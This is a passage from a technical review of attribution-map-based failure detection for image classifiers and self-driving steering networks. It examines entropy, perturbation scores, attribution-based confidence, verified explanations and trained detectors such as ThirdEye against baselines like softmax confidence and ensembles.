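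The CelebA maps in *Cluster Paths* avoid this difficulty. They marked hair for correct predictions and facial features for wrong ones. All five classes were hair types or colours (one was "bald"), so a map centred on the nose would be unusual for nearly any of them. But the finding is again based on four photographs, and some of the recorded failures in the dataset may be labelling errors. In one group of eight faces that the network classified as blond, four were counted as mistakes although the hair was very light brown. In such cases, we expect the map to mark the hair as usual.

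*Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019) compares a right and a wrong prediction with the same label. Inception V3, a convolutional network, labelled both a matchstick and an orange "matchstick". The paper divided the score among the channels of a late layer instead of among pixels. A few channels contributed most of the score for the real matchstick, whereas the contributions were spread more evenly for the orange. The logits were 15.8 and 11.7 respectively, which the paper describes as hard to tell apart. More broadly, it reports that wrong predictions had a regular pattern that differed from that of correct ones. Comparing predictions with the same label is a better design than comparing across labels, though the published illustration is a single pair of images.

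Maps for wrong predictions can also look different depending on how the network was trained. *Towards Generalization in Subitizing with Neuro-Symbolic Loss using Holographic Reduced Representations* (2023) trained networks to count the objects in a picture, using two loss functions, the quantities that training tries to reduce. With the standard loss, maps for wrong counts often had bright "bridges" between separate objects. With the other loss, maps for wrong counts showed either filled-in objects or broken edges, while maps for correct counts usually had nearly complete edges surrounded by noise. These descriptions also come from sample pictures. If the samples are representative, a detector designed to find bridges would miss the second network's failures.

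Attribution maps may follow several patterns within one network. *Fibres of Failure* grouped the inputs to a digit classifier by how the network responded to them and found 39 groups in which the network tended to fail. In three of these groups, it tended to misclassify 5s as 8s. Some images in those three groups had clear maps, some had noisy maps, and some had the blank maps described earlier. The researchers chose the clearest and noisiest examples to display, so the pictures show the range of maps but not how common each type was.

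A second experiment in *Cluster Paths* shows why a compact map can accompany a wrong label. In the training images, cats usually had a red square and dogs a blue one. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same pattern, but 54% when the colours were random. In the sample maps, nearly all the attribution fell on the square if it was red or blue, but it scattered if the square was green or cyan. With random colours, a red square is as likely to be on a dog as on a cat, so the network would be wrong about half the time on images with red or blue squares. The maps would be equally compact whether the label was right or wrong, because compactness here indicates only that the square had a colour the network relied on.

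### Averages over many images

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared right and wrong predictions over many more images. They trained 18-layer ResNets on one synthetic task and two chest X-ray tasks. In the synthetic task, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. During training, the position of a box in a bottom corner indicated the answer. The positions were reversed in the test images, so a network that relied on the box would get every answer wrong.

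The X-ray tasks used milder versions of the same trap. For enlarged hearts, most of the sick patients in the training set came from one X-ray source, and most in the test set from another. For pneumonia, the difference was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers also trained networks without either trap. They averaged integrated-gradients maps separately over correct and incorrect predictions, using 100 images for each of ten trained networks.

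The average maps were obviously different in the synthetic task but not in the X-rays, with or without the trap. Chest X-rays all have much the same layout, so a consistent shift in the regions the network relied on should have been visible in the average. This is evidence against the typicality claim for the X-ray tasks and suggests that the synthetic result depended on a misleading cue at a fixed place.

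The evidence against compactness is weaker. Averaging ten compact maps centred on different places produces a diffuse map, so an average does not show how scattered each map is. The researchers also took absolute values, which removes any difference in negative relevance, and smoothed the maps. They compared the results by eye and did not calculate a failure score. A difference in entropy between right and wrong predictions could have gone unnoticed.

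Averaging pixels is less suitable for ordinary photographs, where objects appear in different positions. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses a grid whose rows and columns are concepts instead of pixel positions. Each cell records whether a statement relating its two concepts holds for the image. The method summarises these grids once by true label and once by predicted label, then takes the difference in each cell. For each class, the two summaries cover the same images except those the network misclassified, so any difference comes from those mistakes. The same design would work for attribution maps if the objects could be aligned first.

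Viviano and colleagues mostly studied whole networks, measuring how far each network's maps overlapped with regions marked by hand as relevant and how accurately the network diagnosed new images. In the pneumonia task with the trap, one training method raised the AUROC for diagnosis from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap for integrated gradients fell from 0.05 to 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. In the heart task without the trap, another method improved the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 but raised the AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.94. The researchers concluded that maps are a doubtful way to diagnose whether a network has learned the wrong thing, but noted that their samples were small and the changes between training and test data were large. These results bear only indirectly on detecting failures within one network, but they undermine the assumption that a prediction is sound if its map highlights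 the expected region.

### Comparing the maps of all classes

An attribution map can look convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong. To address this, Paxton and colleagues developed global class activation probabilistic mapping, which computes a Grad-CAM map for every possible class and assigns each pixel to the class with the strongest activation there. A lesion that looks uniformly important in the map for the predicted class may then be divided between two diagnoses.

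They compared the map with an outline of the lesion and measured how much of the lesion and how much of the surrounding skin the map covers. They tested MobileNetV2 (a small convolutional network) and a vision transformer on two public collections of skin photographs, using three diagnoses from each. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should rise with coverage of the lesion and fall with coverage of the skin. The table gives the correlations with accuracy.

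| Network and data | Coverage of lesion | Coverage of surrounding skin |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ISIC 2017 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV2, ISIC 2019 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Vision transformer, ISIC 2017 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Vision transformer, ISIC 2019 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

The first column supports the hypothesis for MobileNetV2 but not consistently for the transformer. No value in the second column has the predicted negative sign. For MobileNetV2 on the 2017 data, accuracy rose about as strongly with coverage of the skin as with coverage of the lesion, which could mean that larger maps in general went with correct diagnoses. Lesion size did not explain the results, since it did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

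They then defined a normal range for the two coverage numbers. Within this range, MobileNetV2 was right about 80% of the time and the transformer about 70% on the 2017 data. Accuracy fell to around 30% outside it. Accuracy was also higher within the range than among images whose top class had a probability above 50%. But that threshold is lenient, because with three classes it only requires the top class to be more probable than the other two combined. A fairer test would set the probability threshold to accept the same number of images as the normal range.

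The final detector was a support vector machine, a standard method for learning a boundary between two groups. It used the two coverage numbers and the network's class probabilities as inputs. The researchers tested it on images blurred at five levels. It recognised between 82% and 96% of the correct diagnoses. It recognised between 74% and 89% of the wrong ones in three of the four combinations of network and data, and between 66% and 75% in the fourth, the transformer on the 2017 images.

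These figures do not show how much the maps contributed, because the detector also received the probabilities and the paper reports no version that used the probabilities alone. The method also used lesion outlines. These came with the 2017 collection, but a separate network had to draw them for the 2019 images. An outline adds information about where the lesion is that neither the classifier's confidence nor its map contains, so any gain might come from the outline as much as from the map.

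### Missing and conflicting evidence

An unsure network may have little evidence for any class, as with the house number, or strong evidence for two, as with the misclassified ape. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, make a separate map for each. Their method needs a network that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of its $K$ classes in place of softmax probabilities. Lack of evidence, which they call vacuity, is

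$$u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)$$

and the probability of class $k$ is $(e_k + 1)/S$. With no evidence at all, *S* equals *K* and the vacuity is 1. Conflict between classes, which they call dissonance, is high when the evidence supports competing classes. The table shows four cases with three classes.

| Evidence for ape, bear, meerkat | Highest probability | Vacuity | Conflict |
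|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | none |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | weak |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.48 | 0.13 | strong |
| 20, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.13 | none |

The second and third rows have similar probabilities but very different vacuity. A detector that used only the highest probability would treat them almost alike.

The method locates the uncertainty by building on FullGrad, a gradient method that divides each output exactly between the input pixels and the network's biases. The vacuity map combines the attributions for all classes, weighted by the belief the network assigns to each. The dissonance map compares the classes in pairs and marks where they compete. In the ape example, it might mark the dark, rounded head.

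The maps may help a person see why the network is unsure, but the network computes vacuity, and can compute dissonance, as single numbers without a map. The maps would therefore improve detection only if the location of the uncertainty also distinguished failures from successes. Comparing classes in pairs also requires maps that respond to the class. Ordinary LRP produces nearly the same map for two classes, so the whole object would appear disputed even when the network had no real doubt.

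### When the class explains the difference

Suppose a network labels 100 images A and 100 images B, and five of the A labels and 40 of the B labels are wrong. Every image labelled A has a map with an entropy of 0.8, and every image labelled B has a map with an entropy of 1.5. B might be "bicycle", a class whose objects are spread out and hard to recognise. Among images with the same label, the entropy is the same whether the label is right or wrong, so it adds no information about failure beyond the label itself.

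Pooling the two classes gives a different impression. There are 45 failures and 155 successes, which make 6,975 pairs. In 3,800 of them a failure from B faces a success from A and correctly gets the higher score. Another 2,875 pairs come from the same class and are ties, each counting as half. In the remaining 300, a failure from A faces a success from B and gets the lower score. The AUROC is

$$\frac{3800 + 0.5 \times 2875}{6975} \approx 0.75$$

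although it is 0.5 within each class. A table of error rates by predicted class would do just as well without a map. It would give every A a failure score of 0.05 and every B a score of 0.40, which ranks the images in exactly the same way.

The confound can also hide a real signal. Suppose that 40 of the A predictions are wrong, with an entropy of 1.0 for the wrong ones and 0.8 for the correct ones. Five of the B predictions are wrong, with an entropy of 1.7 for the wrong ones and 1.5 for the correct ones. Entropy separates wrong from correct predictions perfectly within each class, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.46 because most wrong predictions come from A and have lower entropy than the correct predictions from B. If we subtract the average entropy of correct predictions with the same label from each prediction's entropy, every wrong prediction scores 0.2 and every correct one scores 0,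 so the AUROC rises to 1.

Distance from the class average has the same weakness, even though it uses the predicted class. If a class contains objects in many poses, their maps lie far from the class average, so even correct predictions can have large distances. The correlations that Paxton and colleagues report combine three diagnoses and could partly reflect differences between those diagnoses. The matchstick and orange images in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* avoid this problem because both received the same label.

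Beating the maximum softmax probability does not rule out the confound either, because a map may encode the predicted class and its error rate better than the probability does. The baseline should include the predicted label as well as the confidence. Another check is to calculate the AUROC using only pairs of images with the same predicted label. In the first example, this leaves the 2,875 tied pairs and gives 0.5. Pooling these pairs across all classes is more practical than reporting a separate AUROC for each class, because five failures in a class are too few for a precise estimate.

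## Scores from changing the pixels the map marks

Researchers can check an attribution map by altering some of the image's pixels and running the network again to see whether its answer changes. Altering the pixels the map marks shows whether the answer depends on them, while altering only the rest shows whether the marked pixels are enough to preserve it. Either test can also supply a failure score if the changes affect right and wrong answers differently. Because the network runs on new versions of the image, this score may contain information that the softmax output for the original lacks.

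### How quickly the score falls

Samek and colleagues devised a procedure called region perturbation to compare attribution methods. They divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by relevance. They replace the most relevant square with random pixel values, run the network, then replace the next square, and so on. If the map ranks the squares well, the target class's score falls quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the fall:

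$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, *L* is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the images tested.

Suppose the score for one image starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 over three replacements. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their average, the AOPC, is 0.45. Replacing any part of an image does some damage, so Samek and colleagues also replace squares in random order. If the random order gives scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its AOPC is 0.15, and the map's ranking accounts for the remaining 0.30.

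The researchers replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three. Gradient maps did worse than the random order on SUN397. The scene classifier was trained on MIT Places, and the researchers attribute the poor result to SUN397 images lying outside its training data. Gradient maps may therefore be least reliable on unfamiliar images, which are the ones a failure detector is meant to catch.

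Samek and colleagues also used AOPC to measure map quality in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where it rose with accuracy as the network trained. The procedure computes each map for the class with the highest score, so it needs no labels. They call the result "first evidence" that maps may help to assess a network's performance, and leave the relationship to later research. Better maps may not be the only cause of the rise, because training also tends to raise the predicted class's score, which can then fall further when pixels are changed.

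The starting score would cause the same difficulty if AOPC were used as a failure score for single images. An image that started at 0.5 and lost the same proportion of its score at each step would have an AOPC of 0.25 instead of 0.45, only because the network was less confident at the start. Dividing by the starting score removes this effect and gives 0.5 for both images. The procedure is also slow, since 100 replacements repeated ten times require 1,000 runs of the network for each image.

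### How often the label survives

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, propose a score designed for single images. They make altered copies of an image, choosing which pixels to change at random but favouring those with high attribution. The probability of changing pixel *j* is

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

where $A_j$ is its attribution and $x_j$ its value. A chosen pixel takes a baseline value, normally zero, which is black. The network then labels all *S* copies, and the attribution-based confidence is the share that keep the original label:

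$$c = \frac{S_{\text{same}}}{S}$$

The corresponding failure score is 1 − *c*.

For example, take three pixels with attributions of 3, 1 and 1 and values of 1, 0.5 and 1. The ratios of attribution to value are 3, 2 and 1, so the pixels are chosen with probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If each copy changes one pixel and only a change to the first flips the label, about half the copies keep the label and the confidence is 0.5. Choosing pixels with equal probability would give 0.67. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, therefore describe the score as a conservative estimate, provided that the attributions are accurate.

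The weighting matters because most pixels in a photograph have little effect on the label, so changing a few at random would rarely flip it and almost every image would look safe. The number of pixels changed also matters, because a detector can't tell images apart if so few change that every label survives or so many that none does. It therefore needs a fixed number chosen in advance. The probabilities sum to one, so the rule as written changes about one pixel per copy on average. The paper's illustrations mask far more, between the top 0.2% and the top 4% of attributions, or roughly 100 to 2,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

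Jha and colleagues use a theorem to justify dividing a pixel's attribution by its value. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, the ratio is the average gradient on the path from black to the actual pixel. They use this average to approximate the network's sensitivity near the actual image. A reviewer doubted this approximation in comments on the NeurIPS page for *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the earlier example of a pixel whose effect has levelled off, with a value of 2 and an attribution of 1, the ratio is 0.5 although the local gradient is zero. The reviewer thought the method didn't need the theorem, as long as changing pixels with low attribution seldom changes the label.

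The black baseline is a more practical problem. Changing a black pixel to black does nothing, so the method cannot test evidence such as the gaps in a handwritten 3. The reviewer suggested averaging over several baselines, as DeepSHAP does. In the paper's comparison on images outside the training classes, DeepSHAP did slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients. The comparison did not include LRP.

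Jha and colleagues tested a digit classifier on MNIST digits and on pictures of clothing and letters. The confidence exceeded 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters. Flagging every image at or below 0.85 would catch 81% of the clothing and 74% of the letters, but also 30% of the digits. Using only this threshold would give an AUROC of about 0.76 for clothing and 0.72 for letters, though using the full range of scores could give a higher or lower AUROC. If the classifier was right on at least 90% of the digits, it was also right on at least two thirds of the flagged ones.

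There is less evidence on misclassification. When the researchers rotated digits by up to 50 degrees, accuracy and attribution-based confidence fell together, but this again compares groups of images. The same reviewer asked for the AUROC for identifying misclassified images, but the published paper does not report it. The reviewer was also unsure that the method did better than Platt scaling, which uses labelled validation images to correct the network's confidence. The reviewer suggested combining the two, and comparing the combination with Platt scaling alone would show whether the map adds anything. Jha and colleagues stress that their method needs no validation images, but the reviewer replied that most people who train a network have some.

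### When removing a few pixels flips the label

The most persuasive results concern adversarial patches, small pictures that an attacker adds to an image to force a wrong label. In one example, a patch changed the network's label for a photograph of a sailing boat from "yawl", which was correct, to "banana". Masking the pixels with the highest attributions often restored "yawl", while masking the original photograph in the same way did not change its label. *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster on the method, reports that masking the top 0.4% of attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with patches. The network's own scores are often high on such images, so the map may help to find high-confidence mistakes here.

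An attacker who knows about the detector could try to alter the attributions as well. Jha and colleagues accept that attributions can be attacked, but argue that fooling the network and the detector together is harder than fooling the network alone.

The patch results also conflict with the compactness claim. Jha and colleagues observe that wrong decisions on adversarial and out-of-distribution images often depend on a small, concentrated set of pixels, which would make a compact map a warning sign. Samek and colleagues treat a steep fall in the score as a sign of a good map, but the same fall could flip the label and lower the attribution-based confidence.

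Both readings can be right, because a steep fall shows that the map found the pixels the network used, but not whether those pixels belonged to the object. Suppose a photograph shows a small ball on a lawn and the network correctly labels it "ball". The map is compact, but blacking out the marked pixels removes the ball and probably changes the label. A bicycle that fills the frame may keep its label because much of it is still visible. Attribution-based confidence could therefore flag correct predictions in classes of small objects, so its results, like those for entropy, need to be compared within each predicted class.

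The test will also miss some failures. Bloomfield and colleagues question whether the method would detect an out-of-distribution image in a region where the network's label is stable. The method may also fail when an image has the same predicted label as the baseline. If a digit classifier labels both a black image and a photograph of a lamp post "1", blacking out pixels moves the photograph towards another "1", so the label may never change. Bloomfield and colleagues expect a safety system to need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

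### How many pixels keep the label in place

The pixel sets of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, show instead which pixels are enough to hold the label. They call such a set a verified explanation, and their system, VeriX+, computes it. With *A* for the fixed pixels and *B* for the rest, the condition is:

$$\|x_B - x'_B\|_p \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \text{label}(x_A, x'_B) = \text{label}(x_A, x_B)$$

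The left side limits the size of the change. If *p* is infinity, all the pixels in *B* may change at once, each by up to ε. Wu and colleagues set ε to 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. The set *A* must also be minimal, with no superfluous pixels.

A verified explanation only separates pixels that must stay fixed from pixels that need not, without giving each pixel an amount or sign as an attribution map does. It comes with a proof covering every permitted change, whereas attribution-based confidence tests a sample. The permitted changes are much smaller than blacking out a pixel, so a short explanation does not mean that the network could recognise the object from the fixed pixels alone.

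VeriX+ starts with a kind of sensitivity map. For each pixel, it computes how low the predicted class's score could fall if that pixel alone changed by up to ε. It ranks the pixels from least to most harmful and tries to release them in that order. For each pixel, a solver, a program that can prove facts about a network's outputs, checks whether any permitted change to that pixel and those already released could alter the label. If none could, the pixel joins *B*. Otherwise, it stays in *A*. Testing pixels in batches saves time because one check can release a whole batch.

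A small linear example shows what the size of *A* measures. Suppose the image has five pixels, and the network's margin is the gap between its top two logits. Each pixel can reduce the margin by a fixed amount, and the label cannot change while the total possible reduction is less than the margin.

| Margin | Possible reduction per pixel | Order of release | Pixels in *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | least harmful first | 2 |
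| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | least harmful first | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | any | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | most harmful first | 3 |

In the top row, the method can release the pixels with reductions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which total 1.2, but adding 0.8 would exceed the margin. Cutting the margin to 0.5 increases the size of *A* from two pixels to four, and softmax confidence would reflect most of that change. If every reduction is 0.6, *A* has three pixels even though the margin is still 1.5. The size of *A* can therefore contain information that the margin lacks, because it also depends on how sensitive the network is to each pixel.

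The order in which pixels are released also matters. In the last row, releasing the most harmful pixels first produces a different minimal set, with three pixels instead of two. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, a better ordering reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356, so a threshold on explanation size is valid only for the ordering used to set it.

### Whether size adds to confidence

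Wu and colleagues measured size on a fully connected network that recognises digits and on a second version trained to resist misleading inputs. They tested both on ordinary digits and on digits altered to mislead a network. The table gives the average number of pixels in *A*, out of 784.

| Network and digits | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, ordinary digits | 177 | 399 |
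| Ordinary network, altered digits | 466 | 562 |
| Resistant network, ordinary digits | 128 | 311 |
| Resistant network, altered digits | 299 | 536 |

Wrong predictions needed more pixels than correct ones in every row of the table. The averages leave out images on which every pixel could vary at once without changing the label. Such images made up 52% of the resistant network's correct predictions on ordinary digits and 2% of its wrong ones. If each counted as an explanation of zero pixels, the averages would fall to about 61 for correct predictions and 305 for wrong ones, a wider gap than the table shows.

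The researchers compared size with maximum softmax probability on digits and traffic signs, using 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for each. They describe size as competitive on both, but similar performance doesn't show whether the two scores find the same failures.

Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on both confidence and size. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common answer among similar past cases, on 700 predictions and tested it on the other 300. Its accuracy was 82% for digits and 73% for traffic signs, where guessing would give about 50%. A support vector machine reached 83% and 75%. Wu and colleagues report no classifier trained on confidence alone, so these figures do not show how much size helped. With 300 test cases, the 82% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a modest gain from size could be hard to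 detect even with that comparison.

Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions also makes the task easier than it would be in use. The ordinary digit network is right about 94% of the time. If the detector were 82% accurate on both right and wrong predictions, then among 1,000 digits it would catch about 51 of 62 failures and wrongly flag about 169 correct predictions, which would be more than three quarters of its flags.

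Size has a clearer advantage on out-of-distribution images, with the AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98 given earlier. Wu and colleagues obtained them by giving a convolutional digit network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, after cropping the colour pictures to the same dimensions and converting them to greyscale. Size also did better than the softmax score on the fully connected network.

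Part of this advantage may come from pixel brightness rather than recognition. Most pixels in a digit image are black and can only become brighter, while a grey pixel can become brighter or darker. If the solver keeps pixel values within the valid range, there are more ways to change the label of a grey photograph, so its explanation will tend to be larger. A count of black pixels might then separate digits from photographs nearly as well.

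The method is also slow, even on very small networks. An explanation took 28 seconds on average on a workstation for the fully connected digit network, which has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. At that speed, 10,000 digits would take more than three days. Explanations took 251 seconds for the convolutional traffic-sign network and 371 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. An earlier version of the system had taken about 1,900 and 1,600 seconds, respectively.

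A gradient map might provide an estimate with less computation. If the network is nearly linear for changes as small as ε, the gradient of the gap between the top two logits shows how much each pixel could reduce that gap, as in the table of five pixels. Adding up the smallest reductions until they reach the margin would give an approximate size without a solver. The estimate would come without a proof, but a failure score only needs to rank images.

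### Adding the map to the image

Tjoa, Khok and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI*, add the map to the image instead of removing anything. They compute a map *h* for the predicted class, scale it so that its largest absolute value is 1, and run the network on *x* + *h*. Their Confidence Optimization score measures how the raw outputs change:

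$$s = \kappa \cdot \big[f(x+h) - f(x)\big]$$

The dot product multiplies the change in each class's output by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 1 for the true class and −1/(*C* − 1) for each of the others, where *C* is the number of classes.

Tjoa and colleagues tested six attribution methods, not including LRP, on ImageNet and on chest X-rays labelled healthy or pneumonia. Correct predictions tended to have higher scores than wrong ones, with distinct gaps between the two groups on the X-rays. The gaps appeared wider for a network with 80% test accuracy than for one with 64%. They suggest that the score might become a new indicator of whether a prediction is correct.

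However, the score requires the true label, which can create the gap by itself. Suppose adding the map raises the predicted class's output by 3 and lowers the other class's by 1. If the prediction is correct, the score is 3 − (−1) = 4. If it is wrong, the weights swap and the score is −1 − 3 = −4, even though the map and the network's response are the same.

The formula may also help explain why the gap was smaller on ImageNet. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and the predicted class again rises by 3 while every other class falls by 1. A correct prediction still scores 4. For a wrong prediction, the rise in the predicted class counts for only 1/999 of its size, so the score is close to zero instead of −4.

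Tjoa and colleagues recognise that the match between the predicted and true classes may cause the gap. They propose using the score to find errors in human-assigned labels. A failure detector has no human-assigned label, so it would have to use the predicted class in the formula. Both two-class predictions in the example would then score 4, so the published gap is not evidence of how well that version would work.

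## Training a second model to read the maps

To use a fixed formula such as entropy, researchers must guess what a failure looks like in the map. They can avoid this by training a second model, the detector, to distinguish maps of right predictions from maps of wrong ones. However, the detector may learn differences that have nothing to do with failure.

### Collecting the examples

The procedure needs three sets of labelled images. Researchers train the classifier on the first set. They then run it on the second set, compute an attribution map for each prediction, and record whether the prediction was right. They train the detector to predict that result from the map. Finally, they test the detector on the third set, which neither model has seen.

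Maps from the classifier's own training images would mislead the detector, because the classifier misclassifies too few of those images. Suppose it is right on 99.9% of 50,000 training images and 90% of new ones. The training images yield only 50 errors, some of which may be labelling mistakes, while 10,000 new images yield 1,000. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) split about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts because, they note, a driving network's predictions on its training data are too optimistic to reflect real failures.

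Video needs more care because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a random split puts one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, the detector can score well by memorising the scene. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) keeps all related frames on the same side of each split.

Errors are usually rare even on new images. With 950 correct predictions and 50 wrong ones, a detector that calls everything correct is 95% accurate and catches no failures. A common remedy multiplies the loss for each failure by a weight *w*, here 950/50 = 19, so that the two groups count equally. This changes the meaning of the detector's output. If an image's true chance of failure is *p*, an ideal detector trained with the weight gives

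$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

An image with a 5% chance of failure therefore gets an output of 0.5. The ranking of images stays the same, so the AUROC of an ideal detector does not change. But the output needs to be corrected before it can be read as a probability.

### Predicting steering errors from maps

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a detector on maps from PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering-wheel angle from a car's front-camera image. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 greyscale frames and made the maps with VisualBackProp, which averages the channels in each convolutional layer, then enlarges and multiplies the averages layer by layer until the map is the size of the image. They call this a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, but the calculation as described does not start from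 an output score. The map shows which parts of the scene activated the convolutional layers, and would look the same if the later layers had produced a different angle.

The detector takes an attribution map and predicts PilotNet's steering error. It has the same architecture as PilotNet and starts with its convolutional weights. A frame counts as a failure if the error exceeds five degrees. To get enough failures, the researchers used a weakly trained PilotNet, whose mistakes may differ from those of a well-trained one. They also trained a version of the detector on camera images. The table gives the share of failures each version caught.

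| Steering angle | Detector trained on maps | Detector trained on camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most when the car was steering gently and made no difference in the sharpest turns. However, the paper doesn't report how often the detector raised false alarms. A detector that flagged 42% of frames at random would also catch about 42% of failures, so the map version may have done better in the first row only because it raised more alarms.

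PilotNet also made larger errors on sharper turns. A detector could therefore predict many of the errors by recognising bends, which are visible in a camera image and probably in a map. A useful control would be to predict the error from PilotNet's output angle alone. PilotNet has no softmax output, so there was no standard confidence score to compare the detector with.

Mohseni and colleagues also suggest that their maps do better than the camera-based predictor from Hecker and colleagues, but the camera column in their table seems to come from their own detector, not Hecker's. Hecker's predictor uses four video frames along with recent speed and steering to predict whether the driving network will fail within the next two seconds. A failure is an error above a threshold in either speed or steering.

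Hecker and colleagues measured how many fewer failures occurred when a human took over in the scenes that the predictor rated most dangerous. With a human doing 25% of the driving, they report a safety gain over handovers at regular intervals of 19% with thresholds of 5° and 2 km/h, and 154% with thresholds of 10° and 5 km/h. The two studies used different data, networks and definitions of failure, so we cannot tell from their figures which predictor is better. Mohseni and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to use more data and compare other kinds of map.

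### Learning only from normal driving

Real driving failures are too rare and varied to provide a representative training set. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses no failure labels. It learns what maps look like in normal driving and raises an alarm when a map is unusual. It monitors DAVE-2, which also outputs a single steering angle, and uses SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image.

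ThirdEye reduces each map to a score in one of three ways. The simplest is the average pixel value. Another is the change from one map to the next, which the paper defines as

$$\nabla h_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big(h_{t,p} - h_{t-1,p}\big)$$

where $h_{t,p}$ is the value of pixel *p* at time *t* and *n* is the number of values in the map. The last is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map to two numbers and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder trains only on maps from normal driving, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

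The hypothesis is about whether the evidence is compact and typical, but the first two scores discard almost all of that information. The average ignores where the relevance falls. The change score, as printed, equals the change in that average, so it is zero if a bright patch moves from the road to the sky without changing in size or brightness. Taking absolute values inside the sum would fix this, and the software may do so, since the paper describes its scores as strictly positive. Of the three scores, only the autoencoder's clearly depends on location.

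ThirdEye sets its alarm threshold using normal driving. It takes the highest score in each short window, fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to these values, and chooses a threshold that about 5% of normal windows exceed. With one-second windows, that would mean a false alarm about every 20 seconds.

The researchers tested ThirdEye on 349 failures in the Udacity driving simulator, where a failure means the car leaves the track. Some laps had bad weather and altered light, and others had bad weather only. In a third group, deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2 drove in sunshine. The baseline, SelfOracle from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), applies an autoencoder to the camera images instead of the maps.

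Results are given as $F_3$ scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of alarms that were right, with recall *R*, the share of failures caught. Recall counts for more:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

The table gives these scores as percentages and uses the change score for ThirdEye. It also includes a re-test from *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). Tonella and Stocco had worked on ThirdEye.

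| Test and monitor | Weather and light | Weather only | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ThirdEye | 80 | 80 | 96 | 85 |
| 2022, SelfOracle | 33 | 69 | 69 | 57 |
| 2024, ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| 2024, SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| 2024, dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| 2024, ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| 2024, ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

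In the 2022 test, ThirdEye beat SelfOracle in every group. It caught 99% of failures on average, but its precision was only 44%. SelfOracle's $F_3$ score of 33 in one group is hard to explain, because its average precision and recall there were 23% and 87%, which give 68 by the paper's formula. Averaging over several weather conditions can cause a discrepancy, but in the other two groups it was no more than about five points.

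The re-test reversed the average ranking. Grewal and colleagues found that the recordings had different frame rates, so they replaced the fixed 15-frame windows with windows matched to each recording. They say this is why both monitors' results changed. They also used a stricter threshold for SelfOracle, the best they found. The lead depends so heavily on these choices that it is weak evidence for the maps.

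The re-test also compared ThirdEye with two measures of uncertainty that need no map. One comes from running a network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, and the other from disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks. Both did better than ThirdEye on average. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles.

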